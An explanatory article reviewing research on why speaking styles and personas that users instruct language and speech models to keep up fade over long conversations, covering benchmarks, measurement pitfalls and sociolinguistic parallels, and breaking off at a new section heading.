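# Why instructed speaking styles decay in long conversations with language models

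## What does it mean for an instructed style to decay?

A language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. An instructed style is a way of speaking or writing that a user or developer asks the model to keep up for the whole conversation, such as speaking sadly, in French, with an Indian accent, or as a gruff sea captain. Models often follow such an instruction at first and then follow it less and less, which is called decay.

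Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*. They gave gpt-3.5-turbo-16k, a 2023 OpenAI chatbot model, an instruction to follow throughout a conversation. Its answer to their first question followed the instruction well, but when they repeated the question after a long conversation, its answer did not. One exchange with a model that OpenAI has long since replaced proves little, but a harder question cannot explain the failure, because the question was the same.

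### What the model has in front of it

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can process at once. The system prompt is text placed before the conversation, usually written by the developer and meant to apply throughout. A turn is one message from either party, and a round is one message from each.

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) represents the reply at round t as r_t = f(p, h_{t−1}, u_t), where p is the system prompt, h_{t−1} is everything both sides have said in earlier rounds, and u_t is the user's new message. An ordinary chatbot carries over only the system prompt and this history from one reply to the next. It therefore generates its fortieth reply from the system prompt, the user's new message, and all thirty-nine earlier rounds, including its own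 replies.

The instruction is normally still in the model's context window when the style decays. Luz de Araujo and colleagues checked this for their own experiments, which ran to more than 100 rounds, longer than 99.99% of the conversations in a large collection of real chatbot use. The longest dialogue for each model came to between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens, and the smallest context window among the models held 131,000, so the instructions were still in context when the models followed them less closely.

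A model can lose an instructed style for reasons other than decay. Programs that run very long sessions condense earlier text to save room, which is called compaction. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) collected 57 long working sessions with AI agents, most of them for programming, and found at least one compaction in 42 of them. Compaction may paraphrase or delete a style request that the user made in passing, but this loss of text is a different fault from decay. Users also change their minds, and a model that drops a style because the user asked it to has done nothing wrong. *SEQUOR* (2026), a test built from 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns each, starts from the observation that people refine and even contradict their earlier requests. But accuracy on that test fell by more than 11% between the first and last turns even when the model had only one constraint to follow.

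### Style, register, accent and persona

Register is a way of speaking suited to a kind of situation, such as formal, chatty or technical. Linguists can measure it. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) score English texts on six dimensions that the linguist Douglas Biber derived in 1988 from counts of 67 features of grammar and vocabulary. One dimension runs from "involved" language, which is informal and interactive, to "informational" language. An instructed style may be just a register ("be formal"), but it may also be a language, a mood or a speed.

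Strictly speaking, only a model that produces speech can have an accent, because accent is a matter of pronunciation. A text model can only suggest one through spelling and word choice. *Style Amnesia* (Lin, Chiang and Lee, 2025) studies accent in speech models alongside emotion, volume and speaking speed.

A persona is the whole character that the model plays, including a biography, knowledge, opinions and usually a style. Luz de Araujo and colleagues therefore score separately whether a reply fits the character's background, whether it sounds like the character, and whether it avoids slips such as a mention of being a language model. A reply can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, a chatbot told to play the user's sister could keep talking with sisterly warmth while admitting that it was software.

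Much of the research uses the term "persona drift", which covers more than style. The 100 "personas" used by Li and colleagues, for example, include a rule always to reply in French, rules about the format of answers, and facts to memorise, so their results bear on style only where the test looked at the manner of the reply. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) defines the term as the progressive divergence of a model's behaviour from its assigned role. The word "progressive" rules out a sudden change, though a style might disappear all at once. Decay here means only that the share of replies following the instruction falls, whether gradually or suddenly.

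### The default voice

A model's default voice is the way it speaks when nobody has given it a style instruction. For most chatbots, this is the voice of a helpful, even-tempered assistant, and it comes mainly from the later stages of training. Developers first train a model to predict the next token across an enormous amount of text, which produces a base model that can continue almost any kind of writing in the same style. They then train it on selected conversations and on people's judgements of its answers. These later stages are called post-training, and *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes the assistant character as "cultivated during post-training". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also treats the assistant as a character that the underlying model simulates. According to Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, this character was rather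 undeveloped in the first version of ChatGPT, and OpenAI and its rivals later gave it more detail.

The change shows even in punctuation. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) compares essays on ten topics written by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, before and after its second-stage training. In about 8,200 words, the base model produced four long dashes and 28 formatting marks of the kind used for headings and lists. The later version produced no long dashes and five formatting marks. The test was small, and other companies' training may strengthen the habits that Meta's suppressed.

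The default voice comes mainly, but not entirely, from the later training. Lu and colleagues looked for the pattern of internal activity that separates the assistant from other characters, and found that it also exists in base models, where it favours helpful human types such as consultants and coaches. The default voice also differs between models. When Lin and colleagues gave speech models instructions about speed or volume only, leaving mood and accent open, the voices were mostly happy or neutral and North American, but the proportions varied from model to model.

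### Where a fading style goes

Drift is any change in a model's manner over a conversation. Suppose a user who writes in teenage slang asks a model to talk like a sea captain, and it later stops doing so. The loss of the captain's voice doesn't show which kind of drift occurred. If the replies have become polite assistant prose, this is reversion, which is decay towards the model's default voice. If they have filled up with slang, the model has moved towards the user's style, which sociolinguists call accommodation when people do it. The replies may also have taken on a style that isn't explained by the instruction, the default voice or the user, such as solemn mysticism about the sea.

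An instructed style can give way to the model's default manner, the other speaker's manner, or a third manner that belongs to neither. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), cold personas grew warmer over 100 turns and sarcastic ones grew less adversarial, which looks like a return to the default. Li and colleagues had two chatbots with different personas talk to each other, and the one under test gradually took on its partner's persona. Lu and colleagues produced a third manner, mystical and theatrical, by pushing a model's internal activity far from its assistant setting. Ding and colleagues report a milder case from ordinary work, in which a model replies in a fresh chat that it has no preferences but names Python as its favourite language after a long programming session. These last two results don't show how often an instructed style drifts into a third manner without intervention.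 Lu and colleagues had told their models to play particular roles, but the mystical manner appeared because they altered the models' internal activity, and Ding and colleagues were testing the default assistant manner, not an instructed style.

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, offer a way to measure the directions apart. They let pairs of models debate for 20 turns and turned each final reply into a point in a space of 384 dimensions, where texts that resemble each other lie close together. Let s_A be the point where model A ends up when it debates a copy of itself, s_B the same for model B, and m the point where A ends up after debating B. The pull towards the partner is then

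α = (m − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / ‖s_B − s_A‖²

An α of 0 means that the partner has not drawn A along the line between them, and an α of 1 means that A has come level with B's usual end point. A's movement off that line counts as sideways drift, measured in units of the distance between s_A and s_B. Average α ranged from 0.27 to 0.67 across models, while average sideways drift was around 0.8 for all of them. On these figures, pull toward the partner accounts for less than half of where a model goes. The sideways part probably includes much ordinary variation between debates, and the points reflect what a reply is about as well as how it sounds.

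Many experiments cannot distinguish reversion from accommodation because the "user" is also a language model, speaking in something close to a default style. Whether the tested model reverts to its default or accommodates the user, it ends up with much the same style. Distinguishing the two requires a user whose style differs from both the instructed style and the default.

### The compliance rate and the degradation rate

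The basic measure is the compliance rate, the share of replies at a given turn that follow the instruction, counting only the model's turns. Lin and colleagues, who call it the instruction-following rate, held 100 conversations for each style and had an automatic judge mark whether each reply followed the instruction. If 70 of the 100 second replies did, the compliance rate at turn 2 is 70%.

To sum up a whole conversation they use a degradation rate, D, the average shortfall of the later turns from the first. With C₁ for the compliance rate at turn 1, C_j for the rate at turn j, and K turns in all,

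D = [max(C₁ − C₂, 0) + … + max(C₁ − C_K, 0)] / (K − 1)

The "max" sets any rise above the first turn's compliance rate to zero, so turns above that rate don't offset turns below it. For example, if a hypothetical model complies 90% of the time at turn 1 and then 70%, 60% and 50% at the next three turns, the shortfalls are 20, 30 and 40 points, and D = (20 + 30 + 40)/3 = 30 points.

A single number leaves out a lot, as a few more cases show. The first three rows are invented. The last two are Lin and colleagues' results for Google's Gemini Live and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni, each instructed to speak with an Indian accent.

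| Case | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | D (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual slide | 90% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 30 |
| Single drop | 90% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 30 |
| Weak start | 40% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 30 |
| Gemini Live | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Gemini Live kept the accent throughout and Qwen2.5-Omni never produced it, yet both have a perfect D of zero. A low D is therefore meaningful only if the model's first-turn rate is reasonably high. The invented rows show that D also doesn't reflect the shape of the fall or its relative size. The weak starter lost three quarters of its compliance, while the model with the single drop lost a third.

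Because rises count as zero, chance alone raises D. If a model's true rate stays at 50%, each turn's figure is based on 100 conversations, and the turns vary independently, random variation will produce a D of nearly 3 points. Small differences in D between models therefore deserve little weight.

Whether a judge finds decay also depends on how much of the style a reply must show to pass. Lu and colleagues sort replies into full role-play, partial role-play (the model still calls itself an AI but shows some traits of the role) and none. Suppose a chatbot told to play the user's sister first says it is an AI that is happy to act as a sister, and later says only that it is an AI. Its replies have gone from partial role-play to none. A judge who required full role-play would fail both replies and find no decay.

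### What a fair test needs

A late reply may differ from an early one because it answers a different kind of question, not only because it comes later. A request for a shortbread recipe, for example, gives a model less opportunity to talk like a sea captain than "tell me about yourself" does. To control for this, Li and colleagues ask the same question at every point in the conversation, each time in place of the user's message.

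The late reply also follows much more text, and models generally handle long inputs less well. To find out whether the content of a conversation matters or only its length, an experimenter needs a control of equal length, such as the meaningless filler that Ding and colleagues substitute for the real session. Without one, the experimenter can't distinguish a model that handles 50,000 tokens poorly from one that drops its role because of something in the conversation.

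Researchers also need to run the same conversations without a style instruction. This baseline shows what the model's default voice is and whether it changes during a conversation. Without it, they can't tell whether a fading style is moving toward the default. Some change is normal even in human writing. When Milička and colleagues split human texts in two, the second parts were on average less involved and more informational than the first. If a chatty style turns drier by the tenth reply, the same tendency may be partly responsible.

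Last, researchers have to check the automatic judge against human ratings. Lin and colleagues had three listeners rate each of 720 clips and compared the majority verdict with the judge's using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The accent judge reached 0.81 and the emotion judge only 0.48, so their accent results are more trustworthy, although people also disagree with one another about emotion in speech. Luz de Araujo and colleagues report 0.65 for their persona judge, based on 250 ratings by one author.

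An inaccurate judge can understate decay. If it passes 80% of the replies that follow the instruction and wrongly passes 20% of those that do not, a true fall from 90% to 50% will appear as a fall from 74% to 50%, or 24 points instead of 40. It is a greater problem if the judge's errors change as the conversation goes on, for instance because replies get shorter and give it less to go by. An overall kappa would not reveal that change, so the judge would have to be compared with human listeners turn by turn.

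## Which instructed styles fade, and how fast?

Decay is easiest to measure in speech, where a program can check the accent or speed of every reply. In some speech models, most of the decay happens between the first reply and the second. Researchers have tested written styles less, and the few they have tracked in long conversations faded over dozens of turns.

### The first benchmark

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested 100 system prompts in eight-round conversations between two copies of a chatbot. They later retitled their paper on persona drift *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. The prompts fell into five categories: multiple-choice answers, the speaker's character, answer format, facts to memorise, and reply language. For each prompt, a short program scored the answers to the repeated question from 0 to 1. For "Always reply in French", the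 score was the probability that the answer was in French.

Across 200 conversations with random pairs of prompts, the average score of LLaMA2-chat-70B, a Meta model from 2023, fell gradually over the eight rounds. GPT-3.5 followed its prompts better but still lost 10%. The Meta model's score also fell when the other copy had no system prompt, so the other copy's prompt was not the cause. But these averages pool all five categories, so they don't show whether a model loses some styles, such as speaking French, faster than others, such as sounding cheerful.

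### Ten speaking styles in five models

Lin and colleagues tested ten speaking styles one at a time: sad, happy, angry and neutral voices, Indian and North American accents, and loud, quiet, fast and slow speech. They used 100 opening topics, such as how to fight off sleepiness, so each of the five models had 1,000 conversations. GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI text model, played the user, writing casual messages of under 20 words that a speech synthesiser read aloud. The first message told the model being tested which style to use and to keep it up throughout the conversation, in which the model gave four replies.

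To judge each reply, one software classifier picked the most likely of the four emotions, and another chose between the two accents. For speed and loudness, software compared the reply with the same model reading the same words normally, so a model that ignored the instruction would pass about half the time. The table gives the compliance rates at the first and fourth replies, in per cent.

| Style | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Gemini Live | Step-Audio 2 mini | Qwen2.5-Omni |
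|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sad | 85 → 9 | 78 → 45 | 72 → 51 | 17 → 1 | 17 → 0 |
| Angry | 39 → 1 | 31 → 8 | 24 → 8 | 1 → 0 | 5 → 3 |
| Happy | 89 → 84 | 82 → 85 | 91 → 92 | 100 → 97 | 71 → 77 |
| Neutral | 45 → 27 | 59 → 57 | 64 → 69 | 7 → 5 | 41 → 18 |
| Indian accent | 89 → 26 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 100 | 33 → 30 | 0 → 0 |
| North American accent | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 66 → 71 | 100 → 100 |
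| Fast | 87 → 80 | 89 → 81 | 99 → 85 | 89 → 62 | 47 → 27 |
| Slow | 99 → 70 | 100 → 87 | 99 → 98 | 81 → 42 | 40 → 76 |
| Loud | 77 → 61 | 67 → 56 | 57 → 73 | 46 → 49 | 38 → 41 |
| Quiet | 100 → 99 | 93 → 96 | 95 → 82 | 56 → 51 | 69 → 59 |

The styles faded most in GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Its degradation rate D, which measures how far later replies fall below the first on average, was 65.3 points for sadness and 49.7 for the Indian accent. Whether an accent fades depends heavily on the model, since Gemini Live kept the Indian accent in every conversation and GPT-4o kept it in nearly every one. Sadness faded in all five models, and D was above 20 points even for GPT-4o and Gemini Live.

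Happy and North American speech barely faded anywhere, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the models' default voices. When the instruction covered only speed or volume, between 52% and 94% of clips sounded happy, depending on the model, and between 77% and 100% sounded North American. A style that matches the default can hardly decay on this measure, because a model that ignored the instruction completely would still pass. The steady rates for happy speech therefore don't show that an instruction to sound happy lasts longer than an instruction to sound sad.

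Lin and colleagues count neutral speech among the stable defaults, and it did hold in GPT-4o and Gemini Live. But by the fourth reply it had fallen from 45% to 27% in GPT-4o mini and from 41% to 18% in Qwen2.5-Omni. When no emotion was specified, those two models sounded neutral in about 25% and 22% of clips, so the instruction to sound neutral was by then making little or no difference to either of them.

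Anger was rare from the start, but that may have as much to do with the test as with the models. For comparison, Lin and colleagues built a system from GPT-5 mini and a separate speech synthesiser, and gave the synthesiser the style instruction again at every turn. Even this system passed as angry only 13% to 17% of the time. Its sadness rate stayed between 58% and 64% over the four turns, which suggests that the other models' loss of sadness did not come from later turns being harder to say sadly.

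Pairs of opposite instructions help separate decay from other drift. Qwen2.5-Omni got worse at speaking fast and better at speaking slowly, so its speech was probably slowing down whatever the user had asked for. Gemini Live likewise got better at speaking loudly and worse at speaking quietly. GPT-4o mini and Step-Audio 2 mini, an open model from the Chinese company StepFun, got worse at both fast and slow speech, as they would if they were really losing control of their speed. Lin and colleagues also measured words per minute directly and found that the gap between the "fast" and "slow" conversations narrowed from turn to turn in the models they examined.

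In the angry and sad conversations, the wording lost its emotion along with the voice, based on GPT-5 mini's judgments of the transcripts alone. Decay in speech models is therefore partly a change in what they say, and the same change could occur in text models.

### When the user adds or changes a style

Lin and colleagues found that adding a second style instruction during a conversation sometimes weakened the first in GPT-4o and Gemini Live. GPT-4o kept its Indian accent in 97% of fourth replies when that was the only instruction, but in 70% when the user also asked for slow speech at the second turn. The share of Gemini Live's replies that were fast fell from 100% to 61% as soon as the user also asked it to sound angry. By the fourth reply it was 46%, compared with 85% when speed was the only instruction. But Gemini Live combined the Indian accent with slow speech almost perfectly.

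Both models could switch styles when the user asked, but the new style then faded. After starting in a North American accent, both switched to an Indian one in at least 99% of replies. Two turns later, the rate had fallen to 91% for Gemini Live and 93% for GPT-4o. Gemini Live had shown no loss when it began in the Indian accent, so even its steadiest style was less stable after a switch. GPT-4o's switch from anger to sadness faded much more, from 82% to 40% over three replies.

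### Instructions in the system prompt

In the speech experiments, models usually followed a style instruction less well when it was in the system prompt, where developers put rules meant to cover the whole conversation, than when it was in the user's message. The difference appeared from the first reply. When Lin and colleagues moved the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, the share of first replies with an Indian accent fell from 100% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 89% to zero for GPT-4o mini. The rate for sadness roughly halved in GPT-4o and fell from 85% to 33% in GPT-4o mini, while both models followed speed instructions at close to the 50% rate expected by chance.

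After this poor start, the styles also faded over the conversation. GPT-4o's accent rate fell from 50% in the first reply to 24%, 12% and 6% in the next three. Step-Audio 2 mini was a partial exception. Its accent rate started at 32% with the instruction in either position, and in later replies it kept up fast speech slightly better when the instruction was in the system prompt.

Text models don't seem to have this weakness at the start of a conversation. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, system prompts asking for a sarcastic or cold manner strongly changed the early replies of all three models, including the text version of GPT-4o mini. The speech models tested may have done poorly because of how developers trained them, perhaps with few system prompts about tone of voice.

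### Newer voice models

The commercial models in those experiments were versions from December 2024 to September 2025. Researchers have since tested newer voice models in long conversations, but none of the following tests measures how long a single style instruction lasts.

In *StyleBench*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) screened ten open speech models and tested control of style in the five whose answers stayed relevant enough over several turns. In each three-turn conversation, the user asks for an emotion, speed, volume or pitch at the second turn, and for more or less of it at the third. Moonshot's Kimi-Audio gave a valid angry reply 69% of the time at the second turn and 16% at the third. Because the instruction changed between the two replies, this drop is not clear evidence of decay. Zhao and colleagues note that Kimi-Audio tended to go straight to a strong emotion, which made the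 next step less effective. GLM-4-Voice improved at the third turn for surprise and disgust.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoleBreak*, ran much longer spoken conversations, averaging about 22 turns, with 310 roles and nine systems. They recorded the turn at which each system first broke its role. The best system, which combined a speech recogniser, a 27-billion-parameter text model and a synthesiser, first failed at turn 10.4 on average, compared with turn 7.0 for Qwen2.5-Omni. A steady error rate could produce these figures without any decay. For example, a system that failed on 8% of turns throughout a 22-turn conversation would also have its first failure at about turn 10. The scenarios also put deliberate pressure on the roles, so ordinary users might see later failures.

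In all nine systems, only 10% to 15% of replies had a suitable vocal emotion on turns where neutral or calm speech was not acceptable. A larger text model delayed the first break in role from turn 6.0 to turn 10.4 but raised the emotion score only from 13.0 to 14.1. Helping a system keep to the content of its role for longer may therefore do little to improve how it sounds.

*IHBench* (2026), which includes the newest OpenAI voice models, tests whether voice agents complete their tasks after interruptions. Success fell with conversation depth in 24 of 26 model configurations, and the exceptions were GPT Realtime 2 and GPT Realtime 1.5. Those two results are encouraging for long conversations in general, but an agent can complete a task without keeping the accent it was told to use.

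Some voice models break down altogether in long sessions, so a test of style has to distinguish the loss of an instructed style, such as a sad voice, from a general breakdown. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (2026) covers models that can listen and talk at the same time. The conversation quality of one of them, PersonaPlex, fell from 4.90 to 1.08 between the first and last minutes of a session, and by the end its word error rate was 98%.

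### Written constraints over 50 turns

For text, *SEQUOR* has the broadest set of instructions, with 1,446 constraints selected from those extracted from a collection of a million real chatbot conversations. It tested eleven models in conversations of 50 everyday questions from simulated users. In the simplest condition, the first message set one constraint for the whole conversation.

Losses in the detailed results are in percentage points, calculated as accuracy at turn 1 minus accuracy at turn 50. With one constraint, the average loss was 26.1 points. The paper's headline figure of "more than 11%" is close to the 10.5 points lost by the best model overall, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, but far below what most of the others lost. With three constraints from the start, the average loss was 37.5 points, close to the headline figure of 38%.

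The models differed widely. With one constraint, GLM-4.7-Flash lost 4.5 points and Gemma3-4B lost 54.5. Size doesn't explain the order, since Qwen3-4B lost 12.5 points and the much larger GPT-oss-120B lost 35.5. Some of GPT-oss-120B's loss may come from missing text rather than decay. Its conversations averaged 95,000 tokens, and when a conversation in the test outgrew the model's context window, as some did, the test program dropped old text. Dropped text can't explain the losses in general, because Gemma3-4B lost the most in conversations that averaged only 27,000 tokens, and most of the models can take at least 128,000.

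Errors by the automatic judge probably make the measured loss slightly smaller than the true one. In a check on answers already known to meet or miss the constraint, the judge accepted 88.3% of those that met it and 0.7% of those that did not, so a true fall of 40 points would be measured as about 35.

Compliance is bound to fall more steeply with three constraints than with one, because a reply passes only if it meets all of them. Suppose a model meets each of three unrelated constraints 95% of the time at first and 86% of the time later. The share of replies that meet all three drops from 86% to 64%, a loss of 22 points, compared with 9 points for each constraint alone. The larger loss in *SEQUOR* therefore doesn't prove that constraints interfere with one another.

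The evidence of interference is better when the constraints arrive one after another. The loss in one such condition was 65.4 points, though this compares a first turn with one constraint to a last turn with three. A fairer comparison starts at turn 11, when models given a new constraint every five turns also had three to follow. From then on, they did worse than models given all three at the beginning.

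When the user replaced the old constraint with a new one, average accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, even late in the conversation. It then often fell faster than it had after the first turn. Models can evidently still follow a new instruction late in a long conversation, but they follow it less reliably as more turns pass. This fits how GPT-4o adopted a sad voice on request and soon began to lose it.

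*SEQUOR* does not break down its results by kind of constraint. Its four categories are linguistic guidelines, style rules, format specifications and number limitations. The pool includes requests for snarky replies, Shakespearean English, academic style and Dutch, as well as a ban on the word "and", but the published figures don't show whether snark fades sooner than a word ban. The selection also excluded constraints that models usually meet without being told, which removes the styles closest to the default voice. If written defaults are as stable as happy speech, including them might have lowered the average decline.

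### Sarcasm and coldness over 100 turns

*The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* has the clearest measurements of written style. The experiment used 100 scripts, each with 100 user messages about entertainment, finance, medicine or mental health. Every model answered the same messages three times, once prompted to be sarcastic, once prompted to be cold and impersonal, and once with no style prompt. A language model then rated each reply on scales from 1 to 7.

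The user's words were identical each time, so the experimenters could compare each styled reply with the same model's ordinary reply at the same point in the conversation. For sarcasm, the distance between the two replies is the average difference in their ratings for harm, negative emotion and inappropriateness. For coldness, it is the average difference in their ratings for empathy and human-likeness. The table shows the average distance early and late in the conversations.

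| Model | Sarcastic, early → late | Cold, early → late |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 → 1.16 | 2.71 → 1.96 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.84 → 1.12 | 2.61 → 2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 → 3.65 | 2.97 → 2.51 |

Sarcasm faded more than coldness in DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini, but less in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Measured as distance from the model's default style, sarcasm fell by about three fifths in the first two models and by only 4% in Gemini. Coldness fell by between 15% and 28% in all three. The coldness figures are less certain, because the judge's ratings of human-likeness agreed only moderately with people's ratings.

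Sarcasm and coldness also faded more in conversations about money, medicine or mental health than in those about entertainment. Over 100 turns, the sarcastic distance shrank by 1.55 points on the serious subjects and by 0.67 on entertainment. For coldness, the figures were 0.62 and 0.29. A test that uses only light chat could therefore make a style look more durable than it would be in a clinic or a bank.

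In long conversations, the experimenters used a sliding window that drops the oldest messages. If it also dropped the style prompt, some of the loss of style would come from the missing instruction. This is less likely because all three models ran through the same program and Gemini stayed sarcastic. However, a model might also keep up a style without the prompt by copying its own earlier replies.

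### Untested registers

Sarcasm and coldness are unusual requests. Users are more likely to ask for formal, brief or plain language, and developers of customer-service bots often want one of these. No published test appears to report, turn by turn, how long a text model keeps to any of these three styles or to a written dialect. *SEQUOR* includes a few such requests in its pool but combines their results with the rest.

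Results from speech are a risky guide to how styles fade in text. An accent fading in GPT-4o mini's voice is weak evidence about whether the text model would keep writing in dialect spellings. Plain language might last because it's close to how some models write anyway, or it might fade as the questions get more technical. Measuring brevity would need a particularly careful baseline. In the speech experiments by Lin and colleagues, replies got shorter over the four turns under both fast and slow instructions, probably because the topic was running out. In such a conversation, a model could appear to follow "be brief" more and more closely even if it was ignoring the instruction.

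### A sudden drop or a slow slope

When instructed to sound sad, GPT-4o mini did so in 85% of its first replies, 32% of its second, 18% of its third and 9% of its fourth. It lost 53 of those 76 points between the first reply and the second. The average model in *SEQUOR* lost 26 points over 49 turns, about half a point per turn.

Both shapes occur within the speech experiments, so differences between models and styles account for part of this contrast. Step-Audio 2 mini's fast speech fell from 89% to 64% and then levelled off, but its slow speech fell by 11 to 14 points at every step. GPT-4o's slow speech declined gradually, from 100% to 96%, 93% and 87%. Some curves flatten only because they have little room left to fall, as with GPT-4o mini's sadness at 9%.

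The position of the instruction may also matter. In the main speech experiments, the first message contained both the style instruction and the first question. The model could use the style in its first reply just by following the latest message, but from the second reply on, it had to follow an instruction given earlier. The sharp declines after each new constraint in *SEQUOR* fit this explanation. The system-prompt tests suggest it is incomplete, because the instruction was never in the user's message and GPT-4o's accent still halved by the second reply.

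The studies also looked at different stretches of conversation. The speech experiments covered four replies, too few to show a slow decline over 100 turns. The early averages for sarcasm cover turns 1 to 33, which would hide a sharp drop at turn 2. The sarcasm averages do show that the decline in DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini continued long after the speech experiments would have stopped. If all the sarcasm had gone in the first few replies, the early average would already have been low, and later averages could not have fallen much further.

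Scoring also affects the shape of the measured decay. The speech judges scored each reply as pass or fail, so a voice that became slightly less sad at each turn could pass until it crossed the classifier's boundary and then fail abruptly. A seven-point scale would show the same change as a gradual decline.

Averaging across conversations can make sudden losses look gradual. *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing* (2026) reports a style that collapsed at turn 36, when the program discarded the oldest text, including the system prompt. If some conversations lost a style at turn 10, others at turn 20 and others at turn 36, the average would decline gradually even though no single conversation did. To distinguish sudden from gradual loss, researchers would have to publish each conversation's sequence of passes and failures alongside the average.

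## Why do people slip back into their usual way of speaking?

People who speak in a style that is not their own also slip out of it, and sociolinguists have argued since the 1960s about why. One explanation is that their usual style takes less effort, so they return to it when they are busy with something else. If something similar is true of language models, it should help predict which styles they lose and what replaces them.

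### Labov's account of attention

The linguist William Labov interviewed people on New York's Lower East Side in the 1960s. In the interview format he established, a person chats, answers more formal questions, and reads aloud a passage and a list of single words. Most people's pronunciation becomes more standard as the task draws more attention to how they speak. Labov proposed that a person's styles can be ordered on a single scale by how much attention the person pays to their speech.

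The vernacular is at the bottom of the scale. Labov used the term for the variety a person learned first and uses without thinking among family and close friends. To hear it, an interviewer has to get people to stop paying attention to how they are talking, ideally by having them tell a story that absorbs them. Peter Trudgill later found the same pattern in the English city of Norwich. *Attention, identity and linguistic capital* (Sandow, 2022) reproduces his results for the consonant t, which speakers from five social classes pronounced in a more standard way as the task became more formal.

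This account combines two ideas that the interview can't separate. People may speak in a more standard way on formal occasions because they know that such occasions call for it, or because they are finally giving their speech the attention that any style other than the vernacular requires. Sharma and McCarthy (2018) point out in *Attentional Load and Style Control* that reading a word list differs from chatting both in how closely people monitor their speech and in how formal the occasion is. Only the second idea predicts that someone trying to keep up a style will lose it when distracted.

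Other linguists thought that Labov's scale left out most of what people do with style. Allan Bell argued that speakers design their style for their audience, and Nikolas Coupland argued that they use it to present themselves as a certain kind of person. On either view, somebody who drops a formal accent halfway through an interview may have chosen to, perhaps because it had begun to seem unfriendly. In 2007 Coupland wrote that such explanations had largely replaced the one based on attention. Labov also later narrowed his claim, describing the attention scale as a way to get a range of speech out of one interview and saying that he did not mean it as a general theory of why people change style.

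This retreat left the question about effort open. To answer it, researchers need a speaker whose easiest style sometimes differs from the one that suits the audience.

### A broadcaster with two kinds of English

Devyani Sharma studied such a speaker, Fareed Zakaria, who presents a weekly programme on world affairs on CNN. Zakaria grew up in Mumbai as a native speaker of English and moved to the United States at 17. When Sharma published the analysis in 2018, he had lived there about twice as long as in India. He sounds largely American when he talks to Americans and largely Indian when he talks to Indians, even on the same topic.

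Sharma picked twelve sounds that differ between the two varieties, such as the r at the end of "power", which Americans pronounce and most Indian speakers do not. The recordings contained 1,810 instances of these sounds. Sharma divided the talk into stretches of roughly a clause, averaging 11.6 of these sounds each, and calculated the share in each stretch that were pronounced the American way. In one stretch about power plants, for example, ten of the 18 sounds were American, or 56%.

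The useful moments were when an interviewer doubted what Zakaria had said. If he adapts his speech to win over his listeners, he should sound more American with Americans and more Indian with Indians. If working out a reply distracts him from his pronunciation, he should shift towards whichever style is easier for him, whoever is listening.

He moved towards Indian English with both audiences. On Indian television in 2012, he made several false starts while arguing that an Iranian nuclear weapon would not be a disaster. He then found a new argument, and for three clauses his use of Indian pronunciations rose to its highest level before dropping again. On American television in 2008, the interviewer Charlie Rose challenged his claim that speaking only English puts Americans at a disadvantage in business, and his speech became more Indian while he put together an answer. It also became more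 Indian when he interrupted himself in a sentence about democracy in Iraq to add a detail about religious rules there.

These lapses were short, and many ended almost at once. Sharma followed 10.5 minutes of the interview with Rose clause by clause. The American share fluctuated widely and fell to about 20% at four points, but the trend stayed level at around 60% throughout the extract, with no general loss of the American style. The whole 56-minute conversation contained about 25 such dips, or roughly one every two minutes.

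The level trend limits what we can learn from Zakaria about decay in models. If a model lapsed at random and then recovered, equally often throughout a conversation, its compliance rate would be below 100% but no lower at turn 50 than at turn 5. But GPT-4o mini's compliance rate for the sad voice fell with every reply, from 85% to 9%. Distraction could explain such a fall only if the distractions grew as the conversation went on, or if the model failed to recover from them.

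It is also uncertain how many of Zakaria's lapses came from distraction. Sharma had to infer his attention from signs such as his gestures, false starts and speed. In three of the four dips he spoke faster, as people might when they stop monitoring themselves. Across all the recordings, though, speed and Indian pronunciation were only very weakly correlated (0.13 to 0.14), and Sharma notes that speaking fast might cause the change of accent as well as result from it. In the fourth dip he was acting out an offer of clean-energy subsidies to other countries, and probably changed his voice for rhetorical effect.

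Sharma argues that Zakaria sometimes lets his Indian English show on purpose, to signal that he is speaking frankly. For example, he ends a complaint about the trivial stories in an election campaign with "Who cares?" A person's easiest style can signal frankness because listeners recognise it as the speaker's own. But answering a sceptic also calls for frankness, so even the best examples of him slipping because he is distracted could be examples of him speaking frankly. One man's broadcasts aren't enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

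Sharma uses the term "style dominance" for when one style comes more easily to a person than their others, by analogy with bilingual people who are stronger in one of their languages. Dominance is a matter of degree and may depend on how early a person learned each style and how much they have used it since. Sharma leaves open whether a style learned later can become dominant.

A language model's default voice comes mainly from the last stages of training, whereas Labov's vernacular is learned first. A model first learns to continue almost any kind of text in that text's own style, which is closer to having no vernacular at all. The comparison between a default voice and a vernacular therefore has to rest on ease or habit rather than the order of learning. For instance, the later training may make the assistant's manner so probable that any other style is harder to maintain.

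### Reading the news while doing sums

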